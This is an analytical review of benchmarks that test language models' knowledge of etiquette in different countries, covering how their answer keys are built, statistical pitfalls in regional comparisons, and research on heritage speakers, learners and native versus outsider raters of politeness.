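With the rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash comes close to the two students. With only the country's name, it scored 65.3%, and nearly all of its errors were on the 797 stories where the correct answer was "neither", all of which it got wrong. It correctly judged 96% of the acceptable actions and 91% of the unacceptable ones, or 94% of the two kinds together. A model that never answered "neither" but made no other mistakes would score 69.5%.

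The "neither" stories make little sense without the rule. Rao and colleagues created each one by pairing a story with an unrelated rule. In one, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. Someone who sees the rule can tell that it doesn't apply, but with only "Peru" to go on, they would naturally answer that thanking a host is acceptable, which is wrong according to the answer key. GPT-4 wrote the story for Austria, not Peru. In the corrected version, the prompt for a "neither" story never names the country GPT-4 wrote it for.

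Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers on the remaining stories suggest extensive knowledge of etiquette in 75 countries. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Singh and colleagues ran without reasoning, was much weaker at spotting violations. It accepted 97% of the acceptable actions but rejected only 62% of the unacceptable ones. General knowledge of good manners may account for part of both models' success. In the original study, GPT-4's accuracy, averaged across the three labels, was 44% without any context and only 49% when the country was named.

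### Knowing a custom and applying it

In SocialCC, as in the taboo test by He and colleagues, models sometimes failed to act on customs they knew. In one scenario, GPT-4o replied that a suggested pork buffet sounded delicious. When asked whether anything about the plan might be inappropriate, it explained that people in Saudi Arabia generally avoid pork. Across all scenarios, GPT-4o showed knowledge of the relevant custom 61% of the time but raised the problem unprompted only 45% of the time.

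GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 58% on knowledge and 69% on awareness. A model can notice a problem without knowing the local custom, because knowing a related custom or being generally cautious may be enough. Wu and colleagues describe a model that avoids giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch friend because it associates them with death in China. According to the answer key, the flowers also suggest mourning in the Netherlands, so the model's choice was correct even though its reasoning relied on a Chinese custom.

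The benchmark also has a behaviour score from 0 to 3, which is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 got full marks in 58% of scenarios and a score of 1 in 42%. In the paper's main text, a score of 1 means that the model pursued its goal but ignored other people's expectations, but in the scoring instructions given to GPT-4o, it means that the model respected those expectations but did not fully achieve its goal. The score also has more to do with majority opinions from the World Values Survey, such as the importance of leisure, than with etiquette.

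Sakhaeirad and colleagues compared models' knowledge of Persian customs with their ability to apply it. Besides the paired stories about following or breaking a custom, they wrote 100 factual questions and 53 questions about social situations. A factual question might be which fruit (the pomegranate) is a symbol on Yalda night, the Iranian celebration of the winter solstice. The seven small models averaged 76.7% on the facts and 55.4% on the situations, and each scored 15 to 27 percentage points lower on the situations.

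The researchers conclude that knowing facts about a culture does not mean a model can reliably reason about what people do. However, the two sets of questions do not cover the same material, and the factual set includes history and geography. In one situation, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon. To explain why, a model has to know that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. A model that gets this wrong may simply be missing a more obscure fact. A better test would ask about each custom both as a fact and in a situation, and count a failure to apply the custom only if the model had shown it knew it.

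### Regional differences in the scores

Rao and colleagues sorted the 75 countries into eight groups using a map of cultural values. The best models did better on stories from English-speaking countries, such as the United States, than on those from the African-Islamic group, which includes Saudi Arabia. Weaker models did poorly everywhere. Increasing a model's size or improving its training helped more with English-speaking and European norms than with African-Islamic ones.

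The newer tests by Singh and colleagues do not clearly confirm this gap. When they gave the three labels equal weight and allowed for the small number of countries in each group, only the Confucian countries and Latin America came close to a clear difference, and they call that result marginal. However, their averages include five small models, which could hide a gap in the stronger models.

EtiCor++ measures regional bias by asking models which of five regions a rule comes from. One rule, which the collection assigns to Latin America, is to hand a tip to the waiter instead of leaving it on the table. If a model chooses the region that combines North America and Europe, the error counts towards its bias for that region. A model that was less accurate on some regions but not biased towards any would spread its errors fairly evenly.

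Gemini 1.5 chose North America and Europe for 48% of the statements, although only 20% of the sample came from there. That region also made up 65% of its wrong answers, while Latin America made up 0.5%. (The paper's formula for these last two figures divides by all statements from other regions, but the published figures add up to about 100% for each model, so they appear to be shares of the wrong answers.) The most common wrong answer was East Asia for Llama 3.1 and India for Gemma 2.

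A model could show this preference without knowing less about a region's etiquette. For example, it could recognise that people in Mexico should hand the tip to the waiter but also think that Europeans do so. Dwivedi and colleagues tested knowledge separately by asking whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given region. The average accuracy of their five models, all from 2024, was between 40% and 44%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

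The scoring may contain an error. The researchers also report F1, which combines the share of acceptable behaviours a model identifies with the share of its "acceptable" judgements that are correct. The F1 values are close to what the accuracy figures would imply if the models had never correctly identified an unacceptable behaviour, but the paper gives examples where they did. The differences between regions are also small. GPT-4o scored 42.0% for North America and Europe and 44.0% for India, with 200 statements from each and a standard error of about 3.5 points. These scores can't support a claim about cultural distance in either direction.

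In SocialCC, Wu and colleagues found that models scored higher on knowledge of countries that are well represented in training text, such as Germany and China. The models had a lot of knowledge about the United States but showed limited awareness in scenarios about it. They did particularly well on the values of Confucian societies. Neither result fits a steady decline with distance from the United States. Comparisons between single countries are uncertain because some countries have few scenarios. The number ranges from 14 for Mongolia to 85 for Vietnam. Brazil has 19, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

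### Answer keys written for foreigners

The Cultural Atlas aims to educate the Australian public about other cultures. It draws on interviews with members of the communities, and experts and religious leaders review the text, so it reflects more than outsiders' impressions. But a guide for foreigners concentrates on what would surprise them. Rao and colleagues strengthened this focus by telling GPT-4 to write rules for actions that are appropriate in the country but inappropriate elsewhere.

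Selecting surprising customs can exaggerate an effect of distance. Imagine a model that applies ordinary Australian manners everywhere. Suppose this works in 95% of everyday situations in Canada and 85% in Egypt, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose that the guide covers every situation in which Australian manners fail, but only a fifth of those in which they work. The model's scores on a test based on the guide would be:

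Canada: (0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05) = 79%

Egypt: (0.85 × 0.2) ÷ (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15) = 53%

The gap has grown to 26 points, although the model and the two countries are the same. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem affects any test that draws on advice about differences.

The guides could also hide an effect of cultural distance, because they are in English and freely available online, so models may have learned from them. A model that memorized the guide's page on Egypt could score as well on Egypt as on Canada, but still do poorly on Egyptian manners that the page leaves out.

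Advice for visitors may also differ from the norms that local people apply to one another. One EtiCor++ statement recommends reading any posted visitor guidelines before entering "a European location", which isn't really a rule of European etiquette. The New Zealand answer key in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) states that people there may use humour in business discussions and adds, "Reciprocate this where you can." A New Zealander doesn't need that advice and may care more about which jokes are inappropriate.

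Checks by people from the countries concerned could reveal such problems, but NormAd-Eti had few. Crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 of its stories by comparing them with the Cultural Atlas, and were told they needed no prior knowledge of the countries. Their approval shows that the stories follow the guide. The South Korean students, who knew the country, agreed with the key on only three of the five unacceptable actions they judged. Five actions are too few to show that the key is wrong about South Korea.

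NormAd-Eti, SocialCC, part of EtiCor++ and the taarof benchmark all draw on the Cultural Atlas, so an error or omission in that guide could affect all of them. Similar results from these tests are therefore not fully independent evidence.

### Labels, difficulty and regions

Models tend to recognise acceptable behaviour more easily than violations, so they would score lower on a region with more unacceptable items even if they knew its manners equally well. This explains little of the gap in NormAd-Eti, because 31% to 35% of the stories in every group describe unacceptable actions, and the English-speaking group has the largest share.

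We can estimate the effect of the remaining differences from the seven newer models' average results when they saw only the country's name. They were right on 86% of acceptable actions, 66% of unacceptable ones and 5% of "neither" stories. If these rates were the same everywhere, the English-speaking group would score 56.0% and the African-Islamic group 54.3%, so the mix of labels would create a gap of less than 2 points. The mix of labels may affect EtiCor++ more, since its tables break the statements down by region and topic but not by label.

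Uneven difficulty across countries is a more serious concern. Rao and colleagues found a similar gap between English-speaking and African-Islamic countries even when the models were given the explicit rule, so ignorance of the rule can't explain it. Models may fail to follow a rule that conflicts with the manners they usually apply, or the stories from some countries may be harder to judge. Gift-giving was the hardest topic in both the original study and the newer one, partly because its rules can be intricate. For example, GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected a bouquet of 11 roses even though the prompt included the rule, which recommends an odd number of flowers but not 13.

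Other items are too easy. An EtiCor++ statement for East Asia recommends always touching someone's head, "as it is considered disrespectful", which a model can reject as contradictory without knowing anything about East Asia. Difficulty also depends on how many societies share a norm. *ScopeBench* (2026) separates 2,348 norms specific to one of 49 countries from 975 universal ones, although its number of norms per country varies widely. If a benchmark doesn't separate the two, a model can score high on a country because that country's items include more universal norms.

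Region names are also a crude substitute for distance. EtiCor++ puts Russia in the same region as the United States and combines the Middle East with Africa. Its East Asia region includes both Japan and Vietnam, although Vietnam is much further from the United States by CFst. The map used to group countries in NormAd-Eti places Malta and the Philippines in Latin America. A difference between two groups could reflect language, religion, wealth or the amount of English text about them, as well as cultural distance.

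### What a regression on distance would need

NormAd-Eti, EtiCor++ and SocialCC report scores by country or region without a regression on measured distance. Eriksson and colleagues ran a regression across 85 societies in their study of everyday norms, but on development instead of distance. The taboo test came closer by correlating distance with violations. For a benchmark of stories, a suitable regression could take this form:

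log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × distance + c × story features + d × country features + country effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A clearly negative b would mean that models do worse on more distant countries when the other features are equal. The story features should include the label, the topic, whether the model answers correctly when given the explicit rule, and whether it answers correctly when no country is named. The last of these would identify stories that need no local knowledge. The country features should include development and the amount of English text about the country.

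The country effect accounts for anything else that stories from the same country have in common, such as an error on that country's page of the guide. Without it, the regression would treat 24 stories about Egypt as 24 separate pieces of evidence about distance, even though they all have the same distance value. People raised in each country would also have to check the answer key, and researchers would have to repeat the analysis for Chinese models using distances from China.

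Even then, NormAd-Eti might be too small. It has about 24 acceptable or unacceptable actions per country. If a model gets 80% of them right, its score for one country has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 24), or about 8 points. Suppose its true accuracy varies between countries with a standard deviation of 5 points. The reliability of the country scores would then be 5² ÷ (5² + 8.2²), or about 0.27, and a true correlation of −0.5 with distance would shrink to about −0.26. With 60 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.25 to be statistically significant, so the result would fall short of significance almost half the time. Doubling the number of stories per country would strengthen the expected correlation to about −0.33.

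## Heritage speakers and learners in studies of politeness

Most people in the etiquette benchmarks only had to compare a story with a written rule, so we can learn little from their scores about how upbringing affects knowledge of manners. Linguists and psychologists have studied this more directly by comparing natives and heritage speakers with learners, who grew up as outsiders to the culture and took up its language later. Many learners, however, have had years of lessons or have lived in the country. The samples are usually small, and heritage speakers fall halfway between the other two groups on some measures but not others.

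### Three ways to test politeness

In a discourse completion task, the format used in the taarof experiment, people read about a situation and write what they would say. Everyone gets the same situation, but they have time to think and might say something else in a real conversation. In a role-play, people have to speak, so someone who knows the right phrase may not recall it in time. In a rating task, which also suits young children, people judge how good or appropriate someone else's words are.

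### Taarof among children and emigrants

For *Cultural differences and moral evaluations of lie- and truth-telling*, Mojdehi (2019) read short stories to 180 children in Tehran, 180 Canadian children in Montreal and 60 children born in Montreal to Persian parents. The children, aged 5, 7, 9 or 11, rated what a character said from 1 (very, very bad) to 6 (very, very good). In one taarof story, Vanessa admires Emily's new ring, and Emily offers it to her. When Vanessa asks whether she means it, Emily says the ring is all Vanessa's. Mojdehi classes this answer as a lie. In the truthful version, the owner apologises and says she wants to keep the ring.

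According to Mojdehi's regression analysis, children in Tehran rated the taarof lies more favourably than Canadian children did, and Persian-Canadian children did not differ significantly from the Canadians. But this result does not fit the published averages, in which the Canadian children rated the lies slightly higher than the Tehran children at every age, and all three groups rated them as good. One reason may be that Emily's story doesn't mention that she wants to keep the ring, so a Canadian child could take her answer as simple generosity.

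The groups' averages differed more on the truthful version. Among 11-year-olds, the average rating for taking back the offer was 1.14 in Tehran, 1.86 for Persian-Canadians and 2.33 for Canadians, so the heritage children fell in between. However, some averages for other types of story are above 6, which is impossible on this scale, so the averages are weak evidence.

The results for modesty are more consistent. In these stories, a child secretly does a good deed, such as cleaning the classroom, and then denies it. In Tehran, the average rating of the denial rose from 1.55 at age 7 to 4.11 at age 9 and 4.63 at age 11. At age 11, Canadians gave it 2.64 and Persian-Canadians 3.03. The heritage children may not have learned this norm, or they may have been learning it later, since their average rose from 1.85 at age 9 to 3.03 at age 11. But there were only about 15 of them at each age, and the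 change with age was not statistically significant.

Growing up in Canada may not be the only reason for the difference, because families who emigrate can differ from those who stay before their children are born. In Tehran, 94% of the families were Muslim, while 55% of the Persian-Canadian families reported no religion.

People who emigrate as adults are natives by upbringing, so studies of them show how the use of a familiar norm changes in a new society. Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville (2012), in *A contrastive study of compliment responses among Persians and Australians*, asked ten Persians in Iran, ten Persians in Australia and ten Anglo-Australians to reply in English to 15 compliments. The emigrants had lived in Australia for at least five to ten years. These were some of the replies, as a share of each group's total:

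| Reply to a compliment | Persians in Iran | Persians in Australia | Anglo-Australians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing | 5.7% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Offering the admired object | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Returning the compliment | 13.7% | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| Asking a question, such as "Really?" | 4.7% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| Telling the story behind the object | 1.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% |

The emigrants disagreed with compliments even less often than the Australians did. Some wrote on their questionnaires that disagreeing seemed very Persian and that they avoided it to sound more like native English speakers. They had evidently not forgotten the Persian habit. They were replying to Australians in English, so the results do not show whether they still used taarof with other Iranians.

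The figures are uncertain. Each group gave a little over 200 replies, so 5.7% and 1.4% are only about 12 and 3 replies, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance. They sorted the replies into twelve categories. The emigrants' share was between those of the other two groups in four categories and higher or lower than both in eight. If the three groups had the same habits and differed only by chance, the emigrants would be expected to fall in the middle a third of the time, so this result is not clear evidence against a halfway position.

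*Socio-Cultural Attitudes to Ta'arof among Iranian Immigrants in Canada*, a 2016 master's thesis, surveyed 60 first-generation immigrants in Saskatoon and compared those who had spent a long time in Canada with those who had spent a short time there. Those with longer stays reported using taarof less, both with other Iranians and with non-Iranians, and had more negative attitudes to it. Overall, the participants disliked the pressure taarof creates and did not want to teach it to their children. If many emigrant parents feel this way, their children may hear less taarof at home than their knowledge of Persian would suggest.

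Attitudes in Iran are mixed too. Pourmohammadi (2018), in *The Use of “Taarof”*, studied 60 Persian speakers there with a questionnaire and role-plays. People aged 20 to 29 used significantly fewer taarof expressions than people aged 40 to 59, and their attitudes were more negative. A dislike of taarof is therefore not necessarily a result of living abroad. But age probably doesn't explain the Saskatoon result, because immigrants who have been in Canada longer are likely to be older, and older people in Iran used more taarof.

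### Halfway on average

To compare results from different tests, we can express the heritage group's position as a number:

position = (native result − heritage result) ÷ (native result − outsider result)

A position of 0 means heritage speakers match natives, 1 means they match outsiders, and 0.5 is halfway between. In the taarof experiment, natives scored 81.8%, heritage speakers 60.0% and non-Iranians 42.3%, so the position is 0.55.

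The heritage speakers' average does not show that a typical heritage speaker scored halfway between natives and non-Iranians. If five of the eleven had scored like the average native and six like the average non-Iranian, the group's average would have been 60.3%, almost the same as the real figure. We would need individual scores to tell whether the group consisted of people with partial knowledge or of some who knew the norms about as well as natives and others who knew them no better than non-Iranians.

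A group can also be near natives on one feature of politeness and far from them on another. Wen (2019), in *Requests in Chinese by heritage and foreign language learners*, compared 35 heritage learners and 35 foreign-language learners from the same advanced courses at an American university with 35 students in China. About two-thirds of the heritage learners were born in the United States, and the rest had immigrated as children. Everyone wrote four requests: to borrow a pen from a classmate, to have a roommate return a library book, to hand in an essay late and to see a professor outside office hours. The last column below applies the formula to Wen's figures, with the foreign-language learners as the outsiders:

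| Feature of the requests | Natives | Heritage learners | Foreign-language learners | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me" (*bāng wǒ*), uses in the library request | 31 | 28 | 4 | 0.11 |
| "Can" (*néng*), average uses per person | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| "While you're at it" (*shùnbiàn*), uses in the library request | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Indirect requests, such as "May I use your pen?", average per person | 2.69 | 3.74 | 3.20 | 2.06 |

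The heritage learners nearly matched natives in asking a roommate to "help me" return the book. Foreign-language learners often wrote "for me" instead, which sounds pushy in Chinese. Hardly anyone in either learner group used *shùnbiàn*, which natives added to suggest that the favour would take little effort because the roommate was going to the library anyway. Heritage learners relied on indirect questions even more than foreign-language learners did. Wen suggests that they treated this form as safe, although it can sound too polite when someone only wants to borrow a classmate's pen.

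The foreign-language learners were not complete outsiders, since 28 of the 35 had studied in a Chinese-speaking country, compared with seven of the heritage learners. The effect of growing up with Chinese at home might look larger in a comparison with people who had never been to such a country.

### Family talk, blended systems and older norms

Heritage speakers may do well in family settings and badly in formal ones because they learn the language from relatives and seldom hear how a student speaks to a professor. Kagan's 2012 study, which Wen summarises, seems to support this. In it, Russian heritage learners who asked a teacher for a makeup test used the wrong form of address, explained at length why they had missed the test and proposed times that suited themselves. But these were all formal requests, so they can't show that the same students would have done better with their families.

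Wen's own study included two requests to fellow students and two to professors, with each pair scored out of 10 for appropriateness. Heritage learners averaged 9.24 with fellow students and 8.19 with professors, while foreign-language learners averaged 8.80 and 7.53. Both groups did worse with professors, but the heritage learners' lead was slightly larger there. If their advantage were limited to informal talk, their lead would have been smaller with professors. The comparison is not decisive, because scores for the informal requests were already close to the maximum and none of the situations involved relatives.

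Work on Spanish also gives little support to this explanation. In *The Requests in the Spanish Language Class*, Chueco Montilla found no significant difference between heritage and second-language learners. If anything, the heritage learners tended to adjust their directness to the formality of the situation. Both groups leaned towards the indirect requests common in English.

That influence of English also fits another explanation, that heritage speakers blend the manners of two languages. An intermediate score could result from either blending or incomplete learning, because a person who has learned half of the native phrases would also score halfway. Phrases that combine the two languages in a new way are better evidence of blending. *Heritage speaker pragmatics* (2025) reports such phrases in oral role-plays by 71 Russian-Hebrew bilinguals and 26 people who spoke only Russian. Each person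 made 20 formal and informal requests. Heritage speakers knew the basic Russian ways of making a request across social settings. When they had difficulty expressing a request, they combined Russian conventions from childhood with patterns from Hebrew.

Comparing heritage speakers who have different main languages can help separate the influence of those languages from a simple lack of practice. *Heritage Russian in contact with Hebrew and German* (2025) tested 26 heritage speakers whose main language was Hebrew, 26 whose main language was German and 26 people who spoke only Russian. The two heritage groups should make similar requests if they differ from the Russian-only group only because they have heard less Russian, but their requests should differ in ways that match Hebrew and German if they borrow from their main language. The heritage groups differed from the Russian-only group and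 from each other, and the researchers concluded that both causes were at work. This design is the most informative of those described here, although families who moved to Israel and Germany may also have differed in how much Russian they spoke at home.

Heritage speakers might also be following older norms, since emigrants take the manners of their time with them and their children may learn those manners after people in the home country have dropped them. If this were true of taarof, heritage speakers would use more of it than Iranians their own age. The evidence suggests the opposite. Heritage speakers in the taarof experiment fell furthest behind natives in situations that called for taarof, and the parents in Saskatoon were reluctant to pass it on.

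None of these studies tests the idea directly. A proper test would compare heritage speakers with two groups in Iran, one of their own age and one of their parents' age. If the heritage speakers had kept an older norm, they would resemble the older group. Even the age difference that Pourmohammadi found may not reflect a change in the norm, because Iranians may use more taarof as they get older.

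### Noticing a breach of politeness

Learners often master a language's grammar without learning to use it politely, perhaps because they do not notice breaches of politeness. In *Do Language Learners Recognize Pragmatic Violations?* (1998), Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei asked learners of English to identify grammatical errors and inappropriate remarks and to rate how serious they were. Learners in Hungary considered the grammatical errors more serious, while those in the United States considered the inappropriate remarks more serious. Daily contact with Americans may have made politeness seem more important, but people who go abroad to learn a language may also already care more about getting along with its speakers.

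*Assessing the L2 pragmatic awareness of non-native EFL teacher candidates* (2020), a modified replication with trainee English teachers, considers whether spotting a problem is enough, since teachers also have to explain what is wrong and suggest something better.

Learners can apparently judge tone of voice much as native speakers do and still miss rudeness that depends on a grammatical choice. In *Perception of prosodic and aspectual cues to politeness in teacher directives*, native speakers of Russian and Chinese learners of Russian judged the politeness of teachers' instructions. Both groups relied on intonation, and neither considered a direct command impolite in itself. Russian verbs also have a perfective form, which presents an action as complete, and an imperfective form, which does not. Native speakers heard the imperfective in these instructions as a clear sign of impoliteness,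 but its effect on the learners' judgments was not statistically significant.

### Language skill, residence, age at arrival and identity

Heritage speakers who moved abroad early usually have lived there longer, speak the home language less well and identify more with the new country, so it is hard to tell which of these factors affects their manners.

Language skill is the easiest factor to separate, because researchers can measure it or remove the need for it. The taarof experiment was in English, so trouble finding Persian words can't explain why heritage speakers scored below natives. Fluency could still matter indirectly, because people who speak Persian well have probably heard more taarof.

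Wen scored grammar and appropriateness separately, each out of 20. Heritage learners led foreign-language learners by nearly the same amount on both scales (1.16 and 1.10 points). The lead was statistically significant for grammar and vocabulary but fell just short of significance for appropriateness (p = 0.056), so these results don't show that growing up with Chinese helped only with grammar. The language that heritage learners spoke at home correlated significantly with their accuracy (r = 0.37) but not with their appropriateness. With 35 people, only correlations above about 0.33 are significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship with appropriateness.

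Years of residence and age at arrival are harder to separate because they add up to a person's current age:

current age = age at arrival + years of residence

Among 30-year-olds, someone who arrived at 5 has lived in the new country for 25 years, and someone who arrived at 20 has lived there for 10. If the first person uses less taarof, the reason could be the earlier arrival or the longer residence. Researchers could compare people with equal years of residence, but those who arrived later would be older, and age is also related to the use of taarof.

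*Heritage speaker pragmatics* groups its bilinguals by whether they began to learn Hebrew before the age of 5, between 5 and 13, or after 13, and finds that this age was related to how they made requests in Russian. It can differ from age at arrival, since a child born in Israel to Russian-speaking parents may first learn Hebrew at nursery school. People who started earlier have also usually used Hebrew for more years, so the result does not show that early childhood is a special period for learning manners.

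Identity may affect whether people want to follow a norm, not just whether they know it. In Saskatoon, immigrants who had been in Canada longer were more likely to call themselves "Iranian Canadian" than "Iranian", and they used taarof less. Feeling more Canadian may have led them to use taarof less, or both changes may have come from spending more time with other Canadians. The emigrants in Australia who avoided disagreeing with compliments because it seemed too Persian are clearer evidence that identity matters, though there were only a few.

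Researchers could find out whether a heritage speaker doesn't know a norm or chooses not to follow it by asking two questions about each situation: what would most people in Iran expect you to say, and what would you say yourself? A speaker who answers the first question correctly but gives a different answer to the second knows the norm and has decided not to follow it.

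## How insider and outsider raters differ

Most studies of heritage speakers and learners asked them to write or say something, which doesn't show how well they would judge a model's replies. None of the studies below runs the direct test, which would have native, heritage and outsider evaluators rate the same model replies in situations that call for etiquette. In some, insiders and outsiders rate similar material, but the groups differ by race, gender or age, and the material is not about etiquette. In others, people from several countries judge social norms, but each group judges only its own country's.

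### Insiders by race, gender and age

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), people tried to provoke a chatbot into hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Asian men. Other people then read the conversations and rated, on a four-point scale, whether the chatbot had broken the rule against such content. Some of these raters belonged to the targeted group (in-group raters) and the rest did not (out-group raters).

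The paper's text says that in-group raters considered the rule broken in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for out-group raters. The results table gives a much smaller gap:

| Rule | In-group raters | Out-group raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both together | 45% | 39% |

Even the 39% looks slightly wrong, because combining two rates of 41% should give 41%. The overall gap is therefore probably closer to 5 percentage points than to 15. The overall difference was statistically significant, but when the researchers analysed the two rules separately, they found a significant difference only for hate speech. The two groups also read mostly different conversations. In-group raters alone judged 59% of the conversations, out-group raters alone judged 24%, and both groups judged 17%.

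Raters who flag more violations are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose half the replies in a set break a rule. Raters who flag 80% of the violations and 10% of the acceptable replies will flag 45% overall, and so will raters who flag 60% and 30%. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which group is more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group have expert knowledge of what offends it, so their judgments should take priority. A similar argument applies to etiquette, since the members of a society largely decide what is rude there.

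The raters' written explanations suggest that in-group and out-group raters noticed different things. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to excuse the chatbot because it had refused a request or added a disclaimer. Belonging to the targeted group made no significant difference to how well people could provoke the chatbot.

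Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared insiders and outsiders on a task with known answers in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit some of their own posts and select the emotions each one expressed from a list of 27. Up to six strangers then read each of the 729 posts and tried to identify the emotions its author had selected. Up to three of these readers shared the author's age group, gender and race, and up to three differed from the author in at least two of these.

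Averaged across emotions, in-group readers identified 29% of the emotions that writers had reported, and out-group readers identified 24%. When in-group readers named an emotion, they were right 38% of the time, compared with 36% for out-group readers. The in-group advantage was statistically significant but small compared with how much both groups missed. Five language models, all now old, identified 50% of the emotions and were right as often as in-group readers when they named one.

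The in-group readers shared three traits with the author, so the main comparison can't show which of those traits helped. All the authors were in the United States, and a shared background may matter more when the author comes from another country.

### Judging the norms of four countries

*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) grouped people by country and used material closer to etiquette. It used 20 film plots each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country read the plots of that country's films and wrote down social rules that the stories brought to mind, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4, wrote rules for the same plots. The rules cover morality and family life as well as manners.

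Another 56 people from the four countries then rated the rules, with five people rating each one. They judged how accurately the rule described a norm in their country, how specific it was to that country and whether it reinforced a stereotype. On the five-point accuracy scale, GPT-4o's rules scored as well as people's for India and Iran. They scored significantly worse for China, by 0.2 points, and 0.1 points better for the United States, which was not a significant difference.

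However, the raters found people's rules more specific to the country. GPT-4o may have scored well on accuracy partly by writing rules that hold almost everywhere, so rewarding a model for accuracy alone could encourage bland advice. Raters were also more likely to find stereotypes in the rules people wrote about their own country. More specific rules tended to seem more stereotypical (r = 0.46), so the researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have avoided stereotypes partly because it knew less about each culture.

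The study has no outsider raters; nobody from Iran, for instance, judged rules for China. The insiders were also unusual, because Liu and colleagues recruited many of them through an online platform whose workers live in English-speaking countries. To bring the raters' other culture to mind, the researchers showed them five pictures of things like flags and festivals and asked questions about the pictures. Every rater did this, so the study can't show whether it changed anyone's judgments.

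### Deciding who is native

Liu and colleagues required participants to have lived in the country for at least five of the past fifteen years. An engineer from Toronto who had worked in Tehran for six years would qualify, but a 40-year-old Iranian who had moved abroad at 20 would not.

Other researchers use different criteria to choose annotators. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether language models can find cultural and linguistic errors in longer texts, such as stories set in Indonesia. To build it, the researchers recruited 44 annotators for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each had to have spent at least half their life in the relevant country and be proficient in both its main language and English.

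Under this rule, someone who leaves South Korea for good at 18 counts as native until 36, and someone who moves there at 20 counts as native from 40. A 20-year-old who left at 10 also counts, despite having much in common with a heritage speaker. The rule measures the share of a person's life spent in a place, which is related to upbringing but not the same.

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) accepted both native speakers and long-term learners of a language as volunteers for *CulturALL*, a test of 2,610 questions in 14 languages on everyday matters ranging from visas to table manners. Of the 15 volunteers, 11 were native speakers of the language they covered. The other four were Chinese nationals who had learned Korean, Spanish, English or Japanese.

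According to the paper, these near-native annotators had more than five consecutive years of residence and study in the language community. But its list of annotators shows only one year of residence for the Japanese specialist, five for the English specialist, and none for the other two, who had only years of study. All four are outsiders by upbringing, although they may know a great deal about the countries.

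A native speaker can be an outsider to the country a question is about. Lin and colleagues' only Arabic annotator was Moroccan, but they searched online for posts about Saudi Arabia to use as material for Arabic questions. They searched in Chinese, mainly on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, and GPT-4o translated the posts and drafted questions from them. Some of the Arabic questions may therefore reflect what Chinese visitors noticed about Saudi Arabia, and a Moroccan checked them.

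Mistakes in such an answer key are hard to spot because they make questions look difficult. Lin and colleagues removed every question that all 15 model configurations had answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer in the key would usually remain, since a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong. The best configuration scored 44%, and some of its apparent errors could be errors in the key.

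For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had lived in the place in question. Their test pairs short questions with pictures and covers Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. In one example, a user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a gift. A clock is harmless, but the Chinese phrase for giving one sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Because a reply can be safe but culturally inappropriate, three bilingual raters judged each reply's safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

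### How often natives agree

Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that raters sometimes agree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose raters call 30% of replies inappropriate. Two ratings picked at random would then differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. If two raters of the same reply differ only 21% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.42 = 0.5, even though they agree on 79% of replies.

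In Bangladesh and Singapore, alpha was between 0.91 and 1.00 across the safety and appropriateness ratings. It was between about 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for prompts in English but about 0.5 for prompts in Korean.

These figures are a poor guide to how uniform each society's norms are, because the researchers recruited different kinds of raters. In South Korea, a contractor supplied the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean ones, so the drop in agreement could be due to the language or the raters. The Singaporean raters the paper describes were Malay and Tamil speakers. The test left out the Chinese, the country's largest ethnic group, so the high agreement there doesn't show that Singaporeans in general agree. Procedures for combining ratings also differed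 between places, and Parrish and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

For *JuICE*, one native annotator marked and explained each error, and another native of the same country decided whether to accept it. The second annotator accepted 64% of the errors in texts about the United States and 87% of those in Bengali texts about Bangladesh. The other five combinations of country and language fell in between. Agreement should be easier to reach this way than with independent ratings, because the second annotator sees the first one's reasons.

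The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. In the Bengali texts, 60% of the errors people found were language mistakes, such as wrong grammar. In the American texts, 70% depended on interpretation. One story set in Indonesia, for example, presented the scent of jasmine as peaceful, though many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits. Two natives are more likely to agree about a misspelling than about whether the jasmine is wrong for the scene.

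Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, report much lower agreement. They hired people to translate 3,674 test sentences from English into African languages. Two evaluators then judged whether a typical native speaker could find each translated sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. Their agreement was very low as measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance.

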